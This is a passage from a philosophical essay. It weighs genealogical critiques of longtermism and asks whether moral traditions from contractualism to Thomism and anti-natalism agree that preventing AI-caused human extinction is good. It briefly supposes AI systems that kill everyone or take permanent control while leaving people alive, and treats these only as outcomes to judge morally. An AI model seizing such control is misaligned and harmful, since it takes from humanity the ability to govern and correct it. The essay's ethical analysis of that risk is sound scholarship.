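In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen recalled choosing Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. At Oxford he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Students at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, mostly rejected it, though they were about as able as the Oxford students and could read the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

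Someone who became a longtermist after finding LessWrong at 19 could have the same worry. With a different roommate, she might have joined a Catholic student society and come to think that the central moral questions are about duties to God and neighbour.

Philosophers disagree about how much such a discovery should change a person's view. Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that the causal story alone gives much reason to revise a belief. On this reading, Cohen is troubled because equally capable people who know the same arguments disagree with him, and their disagreement would be just as troubling if they had studied where he did. Andreas Mogensen's *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2016) also traces the anxiety to disagreement. On his account, imagining a different upbringing draws attention to people who had that upbringing and believe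 something else.

Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) argues that a person should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that she has good reason, independent of that belief, to think she is mistaken. Lacking independent proof of her reliability is not enough. Hardly anyone could give such a proof for their moral beliefs as a whole, so requiring one would lead to doubt about everything. The rule also limits what the example above shows. The researcher's starting credence of 0.2 came from her own reading of the arguments, which her community probably shaped too. If she set aside every judgement that her upbringing had influenced, she would have nothing left to reason with.

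In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), Amia Srinivasan considers that a person may simply be lucky in her origins. Someone whose parents taught her that racism is wrong owes the belief to her upbringing, and she may well know it to be true. A defender of effective altruism could likewise say that the movement attracts people who reason unusually well about ethics, so their agreement tracks the truth more closely than most groups' does. That would keep the ratio above 1, but members' confidence in themselves cannot establish that they reason so well. Srinivasan also argues that because ideas help to make the social world, a genealogy can show what an idea does for the people who use it, as well as test whether a belief is justified. Gebru and Torres make this kind of point about the language of safety, and they could be right about what talk of extinction does for AI companies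 even if the risk of extinction is real.

### What the history can support

Critics could conclude from an unflattering history that a view on the list is false, that people should be less confident in it, or that whoever drew up the list searched too narrowly.

The history gives almost no support to the first conclusion, and most of it does not concern the moral views on the usual lists. Henry Sidgwick considered in *The Methods of Ethics* whether a larger population could be better because it contained more total happiness. The book was first published in 1874, nine years before Galton coined the word "eugenics". Torres grants that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian, but insists that utilitarianism has had a huge influence on all three movements. Rejecting moral views because of who held or shaped them would also exclude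 too much. Immanuel Kant, a main source for the moral constraint against using people merely as a means, ranked the human races in his lectures, yet few critics would strike that constraint from a list because of it.

When a view's history does point to a real defect, a critic can usually state the defect directly. Total utilitarianism seems to imply that killing people and replacing them with happier ones could in principle be right. That is a serious objection, and it would be just as serious if utilitarianism had no historical connection to eugenics.

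The second conclusion is better supported, but mainly by evidence other than ancestry. Huxley's opinions in 1957 do not show what led an engineer to total utilitarianism in 2020. It is better evidence that most respondents to the movement's 2019 survey chose consequentialism, while professional philosophers split among several theories. Under Vavova's rule, this difference gives an effective altruist an independent reason for doubt, because philosophers who know the arguments disagree with her.

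That gap has two possible explanations. People may become consequentialists after they join, in which case the community helped cause the belief. Or people who are already consequentialists may be more likely to join. If so, the community did not bias them towards the view, but their agreement is still no further evidence for it, because people who disagreed tended to stay away. Under either explanation, a member should not become more confident in the view because her colleagues share it.

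The third conclusion is the best supported. It does not require showing that any belief is unreliable, because a community's moral views can all be correct while it remains unaware of others. Overlap in people, funders and reading is good evidence that a community has considered only a narrow range of views, and Gebru and Torres document plenty of such overlap. Brennan, who rejects most of their argument, agrees that the discussion needs more people who did not read science fiction obsessively at 16.

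This inference doesn't depend much on eugenics either. If the same community had descended from the Quakers and spoken to as few outsiders, its search would have been just as narrow.

A narrow search can also lower confidence indirectly. Suppose the researcher gives total utilitarianism a credence of 0.5, splits 0.45 between two other views, and reserves 0.05 for views she has not thought of. She then realises that she found all three views through one circle of friends and writers, and raises the reserve to 0.2. If she reduces the other credences in proportion, total utilitarianism falls to 0.42, though she has learned nothing against it. Nobody can score an intervention on a view that nobody has described, so the practical use of the reserve is as a reason to look for the missing views.

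Gebru and Torres's history also matters for scoring. Torres points out that Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms and a year later expanded the definition to include utilitarian considerations. Anyone who scores an intervention by its effect on existential risk therefore relies on an idea of humanity's potential that may not fit every view on the list. If prejudice is as widespread in the community as Gebru and Torres say, its members may also overlook harms to marginalised groups when they forecast an intervention's effects, even if their list includes every moral view.

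### The critics' own origins

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the method to Gebru and Torres themselves. The post claims that their complaints about progress descend from Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism, and that nineteenth-century reactionaries took up these attacks. On this account, the tradition moved from the political right to the left after the Second World War and 1968, and took its modern form in the environmental and anti-globalisation activism of the 1990s. The post gives this tradition an acronym longer than TESCREAL. One reader asked whether the post was satire, and another asked how to check its claims. The writer admitted leaving out the sources and promised to provide them in later posts.

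Even if every step of that story were true, it would not show that AGI is a good idea. Anyone who finds the story irrelevant to Gebru and Torres's arguments should find the line from Galton to longtermism irrelevant for the same reason. A commenter restated the post's claim more modestly, saying that critics have absorbed contestable ideas from an old tradition and now take them for common sense. This is another case of the ratio of 1, and it can apply to people on either side.

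Gebru's own view of effective altruism is open to the same objection about its origin. She recalls that the movement "rubbed me the wrong way" when someone first described it to her, because it seemed abstract and detached from the people around her. She later felt that its power over funding was preventing her from doing her job. By the standard she applies to others, her sense that the movement is wrong is weak evidence that it is. The objection doesn't affect her argument that engineers cannot properly test a system with no defined use, because anyone can assess that argument without knowing who made it.

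Torres held longtermism for years and then dropped it, so they were not simply bound to the views of one circle. This is modest evidence, because people leave movements over bad company as well as bad arguments, and Torres describes being upset by the attitudes they found in the movement.

Brennan also argues from origins. Near the end of the essay, which appeared in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan says that Torres's critique comes from a "complete rejection of technological progress". Torres has written in favour of slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and Brennan reasonably objects that many disabled people depend on technology to live. But that is an objection to Torres's own programme, and a person who wants to end economic growth could still be right that longtermists overlook important moral views.

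A critic who wins the argument about origins also raises the credence in her own view by less than she may expect. In the example, the researcher's credence in total utilitarianism drops from 0.43 to 0.2, and the combined credence in the rival views rises from 0.57 to 0.8. The rival views share that increase in proportion to their earlier credences, so the critic's view gets only part of it, and some goes to views that neither side holds.

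## Whether missing views change the verdict on preventing extinction

AI safety depends most on the judgement that it would be good to stop AI from killing everyone. If some neglected moral tradition implied that this would be bad or make no difference, critics would have a powerful example of the harm that considering too few views can do. One can test this by adding neglected views one at a time and checking whether each implies that preventing extinction is good, bad or neutral.

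Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that some longtermists define "humanity" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, including machines. Two people who agree that human extinction would be terrible may therefore want different things. To avoid this ambiguity, Torres considers an AI that kills every member of our species and has no moral value of its own. The test here uses the same case.

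Torres also separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. People disagree about whether the permanent absence of humans would be a further loss, make no difference, or be an improvement.

### Reasons that do not need a vast future

*The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord's book and the community's best-known one on preventing extinction, gives five grounds for preventing existential catastrophe, so its case does not rest on total utilitarianism alone. The first is the present, since billions of people would die. The second is the future, which could hold far more people and far better lives than the past did. The third is a duty to the past, because earlier generations handed down projects and achievements that only later ones can continue. The fourth is humanity's character. Ord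 treats humanity as if it were a single agent, and thinks it lacks prudence and patience when it gambles with its own survival. The fifth is cosmic significance, because if there is no other intelligent life, humans may be the only beings in the universe who can act on what is right and wrong.

Only the ground about the future depends on the premise that extra happy lives make the world better, so someone who rejects that premise can accept the other four. But Ord assembled these grounds to support a conclusion he already held, so they are a poor test of whether other traditions agree. The views of philosophers who reject his premises are a better test.

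Contractualists start from what people can justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered for it, the resulting extinction would wrong no one. But people who built an AI that killed everyone would wrong everyone alive, so contractualists still have reason to prevent it.

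Torres comes close to this position. With some qualifications, Torres thinks extinction is bad only because of what happens to people as it occurs, but still favours doing a great deal to prevent it. People who knew everyone was about to die might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, since nobody could tell them life would go on.

The ancient philosopher Epicurus held that death does not harm the person who dies, because she no longer exists to be harmed. Someone who agrees with him, and who also thinks the absence of humans makes no difference, would have no reason to call it bad if an AI killed everyone instantly and without warning. Few people hold both beliefs, but those who do are an exception to the agreement that extinction is bad.

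Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, gives a reason to prevent extinction that also covers painless and voluntary extinction. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such value is to sustain it. This does not require creating as many happy people as possible. Similarly, a curator who values a painting wants to keep it but need not commission ten thousand more. Frick's reason for ensuring survival would therefore apply equally to a humanity of one billion and a humanity of ten billion.

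Like anyone who thinks adding people is morally neutral, Frick faces a problem that the philosopher John Broome calls greediness. Suppose a policy harms some people and also causes others to exist. If the additions are neutral, they seem able to cancel out the harm, making the policy no worse overall, even though no one gains in compensation. Frick's appeal to humanity itself gives a reason to prevent extinction without treating extra people as a benefit, but people who share his starting point still need an answer to Broome.

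In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Beard and Kaczmarek, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to both Frick and Finneron-Burns. They note that if the loss of potential people does not count, causing extinction is in at least one way less wrong than many have thought. It would still be wrong, but to a lesser degree.

Samuel Scheffler argues from what living people care about. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects that many projects would then seem pointless to them, including ones they would never have lived to see completed, such as a long search for a cancer cure. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, because humanity's imminent disappearance would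 do more than our own deaths to stop us from valuing other things.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, finds further reasons in our existing attachments and in a conservative disposition to preserve what we value. Greaves, reviewing the book, lists four kinds of reason: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. None of them is a duty to promote the good, so a person who finds utilitarian arithmetic repellent can accept Scheffler's account completely. This makes it an unusually useful addition to a list of views.

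Scheffler's account depends on people's psychology. Someone who could happily go on gardening, knowing the world would end thirty days after their own death, lacks some of the reasons he describes. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, accepts Scheffler's conclusion but explains it differently. Scheffler emphasizes contributing to the well-being of later generations, while Metz thinks that attachment to humanity's future is what gives life meaning, whether or not one contributes to it.

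### Religious and relational views

The AI safety community differs most from the rest of the world in religion, so religious ethics is the obvious place to look for a different answer. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Stefan Riedener (2021) works from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose writings still shape Catholic thought. He considers the case where humans cause their own extinction and no other intelligence replaces them, and finds three objections to it that do not depend on maximising happiness.

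Aquinas thought that God gave every creature natural inclinations and that people can read part of God's plan from them. One is the inclination to have and raise children. On this view, individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If humanity wiped itself out, it would permanently fail in every part of its purpose.

Riedener also appeals to humility. Aquinas considered pride the gravest sin, and he thought decisions about life and death belong to God. A species that died because it could not control its own inventions would have overrated its powers and, in doing so, prevented an enormous number of lives. The remaining objection is that extinction would remove the only bodily creatures that, according to Aquinas, bear the image of God. A utilitarian would see only a difference of degree between a contented lizard on an otherwise empty Earth and a flourishing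 civilisation, but Aquinas thought a universe without rational creatures would lack a kind of goodness that other creatures could not replace, however many there were.

Riedener thinks Christians can accept these arguments without adopting everything Aquinas believed about sex or the death penalty. He also mentions Christian views that weigh against preventing extinction. Paul seems to suggest that it would be best if everyone were celibate, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, thought reproduction evil, though neither view supports killing anyone. Aquinas is about as central a choice as a Christian ethicist could make, though a sceptic might suspect the choice was convenient, since an institute with close ties to effective altruism published Riedener's paper.

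Official Catholic teaching also favors preventing extinction. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, discusses autonomous weapons and calls for serious attention to researchers' concern that such technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity itself. The note also bases human dignity on creation in God's image and denies that a person's worth depends on particular abilities. On this view, an AI could not take humanity's place merely by being cleverer. *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, an article for a Catholic publication, goes further than the note and looks to scripture and the early Church for reasons to help prevent existential catastrophe.

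Some believers think preventing extinction calls for no action, because God will not let humanity die. That is mostly a belief about probability. Suppose secular forecasters put the risk at 10% and a safety programme would halve it. A Christian who is 90% sure that God would step in puts the risk at 1%, so she expects the programme to reduce it by half a percentage point, while the forecasters expect a reduction of five. She still thinks the programme is beneficial, and she may value human survival more than they do.

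A believer in providence should discount the programme to prevent extinction only if she expects God to act independently of human precautions. If God protects people partly through their own care, the programme may be part of that protection. Riedener compares this to road safety, where Christians who trust in providence still stop at red lights and check their brakes. He adds that scripture offers little reassurance about extinction, since in the Book of Revelation the nations gather for war just before heaven and earth disappear.

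A believer might say that if God permitted the end of humanity, it would be for the best. This is a claim about value, so it could in principle reverse the verdict that extinction is worth preventing. Riedener answers that people cannot use God's purposes as a guide when they do not understand them. Similarly, few Christians infer from their belief in heaven that murder is harmless.

Dominic Roser is less sure that providence makes no difference. In his chapter of *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), which he edited with Riedener and Huppenbauer, he finds a tension between effective altruists' wish to control outcomes and a Christian tradition of trusting in God. Riedener suspects it is unstable to hold that providence makes precautions only somewhat less necessary, because that would let Christians check their brakes half as often as atheists.

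In the same book, Calvin Baker describes the ultimate good in Buddhism as leaving the cycle of rebirth. Human extinction would not achieve that for anyone who is reborn as another kind of being, and many Buddhists regard a human life as a rare chance to reach liberation. So someone who seeks an end to existence as we know it can still consider human extinction a loss.

In *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), Thaddeus Metz builds a moral theory from sub-Saharan sources, including the saying that a person is a person through other persons. He holds that people have dignity because they can commune with others, which means sharing a way of life with them and caring about how their lives go. An act is wrong if it fails to respect that capacity. AI developers who gambled with everyone's life would exclude billions of people from a decision about their own survival, and if the gamble failed, they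 would destroy every human relationship. The theory gives weaker grounds for objecting to a peaceful, voluntary end to humanity, since respect is owed to those who exist.

Other African thinkers could fill that gap. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, for example, emphasised a duty to the ancestors to leave the land in good condition for posterity, which makes little sense if there is no posterity. Two philosophers cannot represent a continent's ethics, but the views of both support preventing an AI massacre, for reasons that a list of consequentialist views would miss.

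### Views that favour extinction

Views on which preventing extinction can be bad are much rarer. The obvious candidate is strict negative utilitarianism, since an empty world contains no suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that, on this view, a ruler with a weapon able to destroy humanity instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. Smart meant this as a refutation, but someone who accepts the conclusion would think that preventing extinction can be bad.

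Extinction by AI is more complicated than Smart's weapon, because a powerful machine would remain after the people were gone. If it created minds that suffer, as in Gloor's scenario of an indifferent superintelligence, the world might contain more suffering than before. Wild animals might also go on suffering with nobody left to help them. A strict negative utilitarian therefore has to forecast what an AI would do with the planet before judging whether human extinction would be good or bad.

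Anyone who followed the nineteenth-century pessimist Eduard von Hartmann would also oppose human extinction today. According to Torres, he wanted to end all life in the universe and so urged people to keep developing science and civilisation until they knew how.

Anti-natalists think it is wrong, or at least bad, to bring people into existence. Roberts (2025) writes in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that this view implies extinction is better than survival and choosing survival is wrong, even if the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. David Benatar gives the best-known argument for anti-natalism in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), where he compares a person's existence with her never existing.

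| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | bad | good, although nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | good | not bad, because nobody misses it |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing with respect to pain, and no worse with respect to pleasure, since no one is deprived. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. Critics usually attack the claim about pleasure. They ask why the absence of pleasure cannot be bad when there is nobody to miss it, if the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody to enjoy it.

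Benatar accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but rejects a "killing-extinction". His position depends on a constraint against killing, because without it his values could support killing everyone. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years, or about 60,000 for each person now alive. Total utilitarians think extinction is terrible because it would prevent so many future lives. An anti-natalist who simply added up harms would find extinction attractive because preventing those lives would avoid far more harm than the killing caused.

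A ban on killing does not automatically require anyone to spend money preventing killings by others. But people would be building the AI, so stopping developers from causing everyone's death is a way of getting people to obey the ban. Benatar therefore has good reason to support stopping them, even though he thinks the empty world afterward would be an improvement.

Radical environmentalists who favour extinction divide in the same way. For the sake of other species, members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement want people to stop having children, and they reject any method that would cause suffering or shorten lives. The Gaia Liberation Front, which Torres treats as a fringe exception, calls for killing all humans. Even its members would have to consider what kind of AI did the killing, because one that dismantled forests and oceans for raw materials would destroy what they want to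 save.

On some moral views, preventing extinction is bad, but these tend to be specific versions of already unusual positions: a negative utilitarianism that expects little or no suffering in the universe after humans are gone, an anti-natalism without a constraint against killing, or an ecological ethics on which human lives count for little or nothing.

People around effective altruism already discuss these views. Gloor and Vinding have written about them, and Ord's 2013 essay explaining why he is not a negative utilitarian suggests that some of his colleagues found the position tempting. Such views are probably more common in the community than among the public, although the share is uncertain. A more representative group would therefore be less likely to list one.

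The community came later to the religious views, which agree with it about preventing extinction. Roser and colleagues found only a handful of academic articles on effective altruism and faith when they put their book together. Secular alternatives received more attention. Greaves is herself a leading longtermist, and Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, a survey for the institute that published Riedener's paper, covers perfectionism, conservatism and uncertainty about moral views. Critics are right that the community started with a narrow range of moral views, but considering more of them has mostly added support for the view that preventing an AI massacre would be good.

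Preventing extinction fails the strict rule if the list of views includes an anti-natalist who adds up harms and recognizes no moral constraints. Anyone who uses that rule and still calls preventing extinction robust must have left this view off the list or given it almost no weight.

### The same sign, very different sizes

Agreeing that extinction would be bad does not settle how much people should give up to prevent it. The table lists what determines the size of the loss on each view. It also shows what each view implies if humanity ended peacefully because everyone freely stopped having children, which helps show whether the loss goes beyond the deaths.

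| View | AI kills everyone | Everyone freely stops having children | What determines the size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | bad | bad | the number and happiness of future people |
| Contractualism | wrong | not wrong | what each living person would lose |
| Frick's final value | bad | bad | the worth of humanity, whatever its numbers |
| Scheffler's attachments | bad | bad | how much people's values depend on successors |
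| Riedener's Thomism | wrong | wrong | a strict duty to take care |
| Metz's relational theory | wrong | unclear | the relationships and capacities destroyed |
| Benatar's anti-natalism | wrong, though the empty world is better | good | harm to the living against harm to future people |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | depends on what follows | depends on what follows | the total amount of suffering |

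Riedener gives an example of how much the value of reducing extinction risk can depend on whether future people count. If humanity survives for a billion years with ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, there will be 100 million billion future people. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth a billion lives in expectation. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction is worth 80 lives.

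Suppose the reduction in extinction risk costs $100 million, and a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000. The charity would save 20,000 people with that money. A total utilitarian should pay for the reduction in risk, and someone who counts only people alive today should fund the charity. If the $100 million lowered the risk by 0.00025 percentage points, the two options would save the same number of living people, and with any larger reduction she too should choose the safety work. If the risk from AI is anywhere near Ord's estimate of one in ten this century, $100 million might buy large reductions. For her, the case for AI safety depends much more on forecasts than it does for a total utilitarian.

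Contractualists may be harder to persuade. They usually compare one person's potential loss with another's, without adding up many small claims. Cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point improves each living person's chance of survival by one in 100 million, and a single worker who would lose her livelihood could have a stronger complaint. But a cut of five percentage points would give everyone a serious claim.

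Riedener holds that the duty not to destroy humanity through carelessness is strict, and that giving generously to the poor cannot make up for neglecting it. This sounds as demanding as total utilitarianism, but it comes with limits on what anyone may do to fulfil the duty. Other Christians see less of a duty. Jakub Synowiec, in the volume by Roser and colleagues, counts all living people as neighbours whom Christians must love, but not people in the far future.

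### What lay people think

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how ordinary people judge extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and questioned 2,507 people in samples of the British public, the American public and British students. Participants generally agreed that humanity should prevent its own extinction.

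In the central experiment, participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit, who used 99% instead of 80%, thought the second difference was much greater because extinction removes the whole future. Only about 23% of the British participants who saw the basic version agreed with him.

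The researchers then varied the description for other groups.

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Basic | about 23% |
| The victims are zebras | about 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people and kills nobody | about 47% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | about 50% |
| Survivors go on to a very long and excellent future | about 77% |

The pattern suggests that people given the basic version focus on the deaths, which are terrible in both catastrophes. When the deaths are less vivid, or the future is more vivid, more people see extinction as a separate loss. Schubert and his co-authors draw much the same conclusion. But this doesn't prove that the 77% reflects what people really believe and the 23% is a mistake. A reminder about the future can correct an oversight, but it can also hint at which answer the researchers consider thoughtful.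 A promise of utopia changes the outcome people are judging.

The effect of utopia fits a complaint philosophers make about total utilitarianism. In a paper whose abstract Queen's University published, Owen Clifton observes that a dystopia with a large enough population could contain more total happiness than a utopia. Yet people think it matters greatly to save humanity for a utopian future and much less for a dystopian one. A total utilitarian who looks only at the sum cannot explain that difference.

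A later paper, *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023) by Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, reports five studies of how 2,147 people in the United States and China prioritize preventing extinction. Participants considered it a priority for society and wanted it to receive far more resources. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change their views.

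In a 2018 survey that Riedener cites, leaders of effective altruism rated work on the far future, such as reducing existential risk, as 33 times as effective as work on poverty. The public and these leaders both want to prevent extinction, but the public treats it as one important problem among several.

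## Where missing views do change the verdict: which futures to protect and by what means

Human extinction is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe, but the term also covers futures in which people survive and humanity permanently loses most of its potential. Using the term this way requires some idea of what that potential is. People with different moral views can agree that an AI massacre would be wrong, but they often disagree about what humanity's potential is and about what governments and companies may do to people to prevent a catastrophe.

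### Futures that count as catastrophes

Bostrom first defined existential risk in 2002 and refined the definition in 2013. The later version covers anything that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy "its potential for desirable future development". He distinguished four ways this could happen. Humanity could die out before it reaches technological maturity, the stage at which economic productivity and control over nature are as high as they can feasibly be. It could survive but never reach that stage, because civilisation collapses for good or stops advancing. It could reach maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reach maturity and then fall into ruin before fulfilling its potential.

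In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp object that this typology depends on a contested idea of a good future. At the time, they worked at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, so the criticism came from inside the field. Under Bostrom's scheme, an existential catastrophe could be a nuclear war that soon killed everyone or a billion years in which people lived sustainably and fairly but made no major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it strange to treat these outcomes as morally equivalent.

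Two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, but a total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's largest estimates comes close to treating these two alike. On Riedener's figures for a billion years of survival, the plateau would hold 100 million billion lives. Bostrom has estimated that a civilisation spread across the stars could contain 10^58 happy simulated lives. The plateau has less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a trillionth of that, so on this view it is almost as great a loss as having no future at all.

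On other views, the plateau would preserve most of what extinction would destroy. People would still have successors to carry on their projects, which is what matters on Scheffler's account, and they would still raise children and bear the image of God, which matter on Aquinas's. If a fund could lower either the chance of extinction by one percentage point or the chance of a permanent plateau by two, the total utilitarian should lower the chance of a plateau, while Scheffler's and Aquinas's reasons favour preventing extinction.

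In *The Precipice*, Ord calls a risk existential if it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, meaning the whole set of futures open to it. This definition does not mention technology. In the revised version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) doubt that it is neutral in practice. They point out that the book's last chapter gives much attention to a transhumanist expansion into space, and that Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Someone who values freedom, virtue or equality may not see why a future without industry is abhorrent.

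The example of a world without farming helps Cremer and Kemp less than the plateau does. Such a world could feed only a small fraction of today's eight billion people, so billions would starve on the way there, and nearly every moral view condemns that. Those views disagree about the centuries afterwards. Cremer and Kemp also think Bostrom's definition has one advantage over more abstract ones, which is that its commitment to technological maturity is explicit, so a reader who rejects it knows what to correct for.

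### Deciding later what to protect

Ord thinks people can decide later what humanity's potential is. He proposes that they first reduce existential risks to a very low level, which he calls existential security, and then discuss the question patiently and collectively in a Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp consider this plan circular, because people cannot tell which risks threaten humanity's potential, or when they have reached security, until they know what that potential is.

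Ord could answer that people can keep their options open without knowing which option is best. A couple who haven't decided where to go on holiday still know not to lose their passports. Extinction removes every option, and a large asteroid strike would remove many good ones. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and they accept that almost no one would want to live in a nuclear winter, but they think people agree on little beyond such cases.

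Keeping options open is harder to defend when one option closes another. A permanent world dictatorship is a possible future, and Ord wants to prevent it, so he already needs a view about which futures are dystopias. Waiting also harms some people more than others. A century's delay would leave humanity nearly all its long-term options, but a patient with incurable cancer would lose her chance of a cure. And some people see no value in certain options. A Thomist who thinks nothing can replace creatures made in God's image would want to rule out a future in which machines replace people, however long the discussion lasted. The circularity objection therefore barely weakens Ord's case against extinction, but it is a serious problem for his plan as a whole, which requires people to rank the futures in which humanity survives before they have discussed them.

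MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, proposes a goal similar to the Long Reflection called viatopia, a state from which society can steer towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He suggests that in viatopia existential risk would be very low, many moral points of view could flourish, many futures would remain open, and people would make major decisions reflectively. Because low existential risk is part of the description, the same circularity arises. Lasting diversity of moral views is also contested as a goal. A believer who hopes that everyone will adopt her faith may see such diversity as a failure, though she would probably prefer it to rule by people who want to suppress her faith.

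Cremer and Kemp would prefer that philosophers study the ethics of extinction (how good or bad it would be for humanity to end) separately from the ethics of different forms of society, now and in the far future. Scientists could then estimate the chances of global catastrophe and extinction without settling either ethical question. The media have repeatedly misreported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. A forecast of extinction alone would be useful even to readers with no interest in transhumanism.

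One of the main worries about AI is that AI systems could take permanent control but leave people alive. Under this division, the scientific half of the programme would not cover that outcome as an extinction risk. Cremer and Kemp suggest that philosophers begin by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject, and permanent subjection to machines is a strong candidate. Religious believers and defenders of rights would have their own reasons to reject it. But a total utilitarian who agreed with Barnett would first ask how well the machines' lives were going.

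### How much survival is worth

MacAskill's essay opens a 2025 series from Forethought, a research organisation, on improving the futures in which humanity survives. He multiplies the chance that humanity avoids extinction, permanent disempowerment and similar catastrophes this century by the value of the future if it does, measured as a share of the value of the best feasible future. With illustrative figures of 80% and 10%, which he says are close to his own views, eliminating the catastrophes would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much.

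MacAskill still thinks work on survival deserves roughly the same priority as work on improving a surviving future, because improving it may be much harder. The ratio is very sensitive to his estimate of the future's value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that he put this value below 1% in an earlier book. At 1%, with the same chance of survival, the ratio would be almost 400.

The estimate also depends on the moral view behind it. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace, with little animal suffering and a restored Earth. On views that cap how good a future can be, they score it at 0.8 of the best feasible future. On a view with no cap they score it at 0.0001, because value keeps rising with the resources people use well, and this utopia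 occupies one solar system when 20 billion galaxies are within reach. They think most plausible moral views are "fussy" in some way, meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

Suppose two people both put the chance of survival at 80% and expect common-sense utopia to follow. One accepts a limit on value and rates that utopia at 0.8, where the best possible future is 1. For this person, removing all risk of catastrophe adds 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and perfecting the future adds the same amount, 0.8 × 0.2. The other accepts no limit and rates the utopia at 0.0001. For this person, removing the risk adds 0.00002 and perfecting the future adds almost 0.8, about 40,000 times as much. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* warned that this scale can mislead, because a tiny fraction of the best future sounds barren even when it represents an enormous number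 of good lives.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare two options. The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of eutopia (a near-best future), a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction, and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table shows the expected value of each option under each of their three views, with eutopia counted as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

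| How the view measures value | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| A limit on good, almost none on bad | 0.77 | −999.30 |

On all three views, extinction is worse than common-sense utopia, but the views lead to opposite choices about whether to raise the chance of extinction from 5% to 20% for a much better chance of eutopia.

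All three views are forms of utilitarianism. MacAskill and Moorhouse do discuss others. A table in Forethought's full *Better Futures* series lists what different traditions would regard as moral catastrophes today. These include most people following the wrong faith or none, for most religious views; more than 70 million abortions a year, for opponents of abortion; and extreme inequality and alienated work, for socialists. The series also acknowledges that, on religious and conservative views, greater wealth and freedom might continue to erode virtuous ways of life. But the numerical comparison leaves these traditions out, so it doesn't show which of the two options their adherents would choose.

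MacAskill says the series does not require consequentialism. In a footnote, he and Moorhouse add that a person can hope for the result of a gamble and still think it wrong to take the gamble, because taking large risks on behalf of other people may be very wrong. Someone who accepts that constraint could refuse the upside-focused option however high its score.

### Consent, self-government and dignity

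Total utilitarianism, the person-affecting view and the suffering-focused view all favoured alignment research and monitoring computing power, but the person-affecting view ruled out a long halt. Three further views concern how a policy treats people while it is being carried out.

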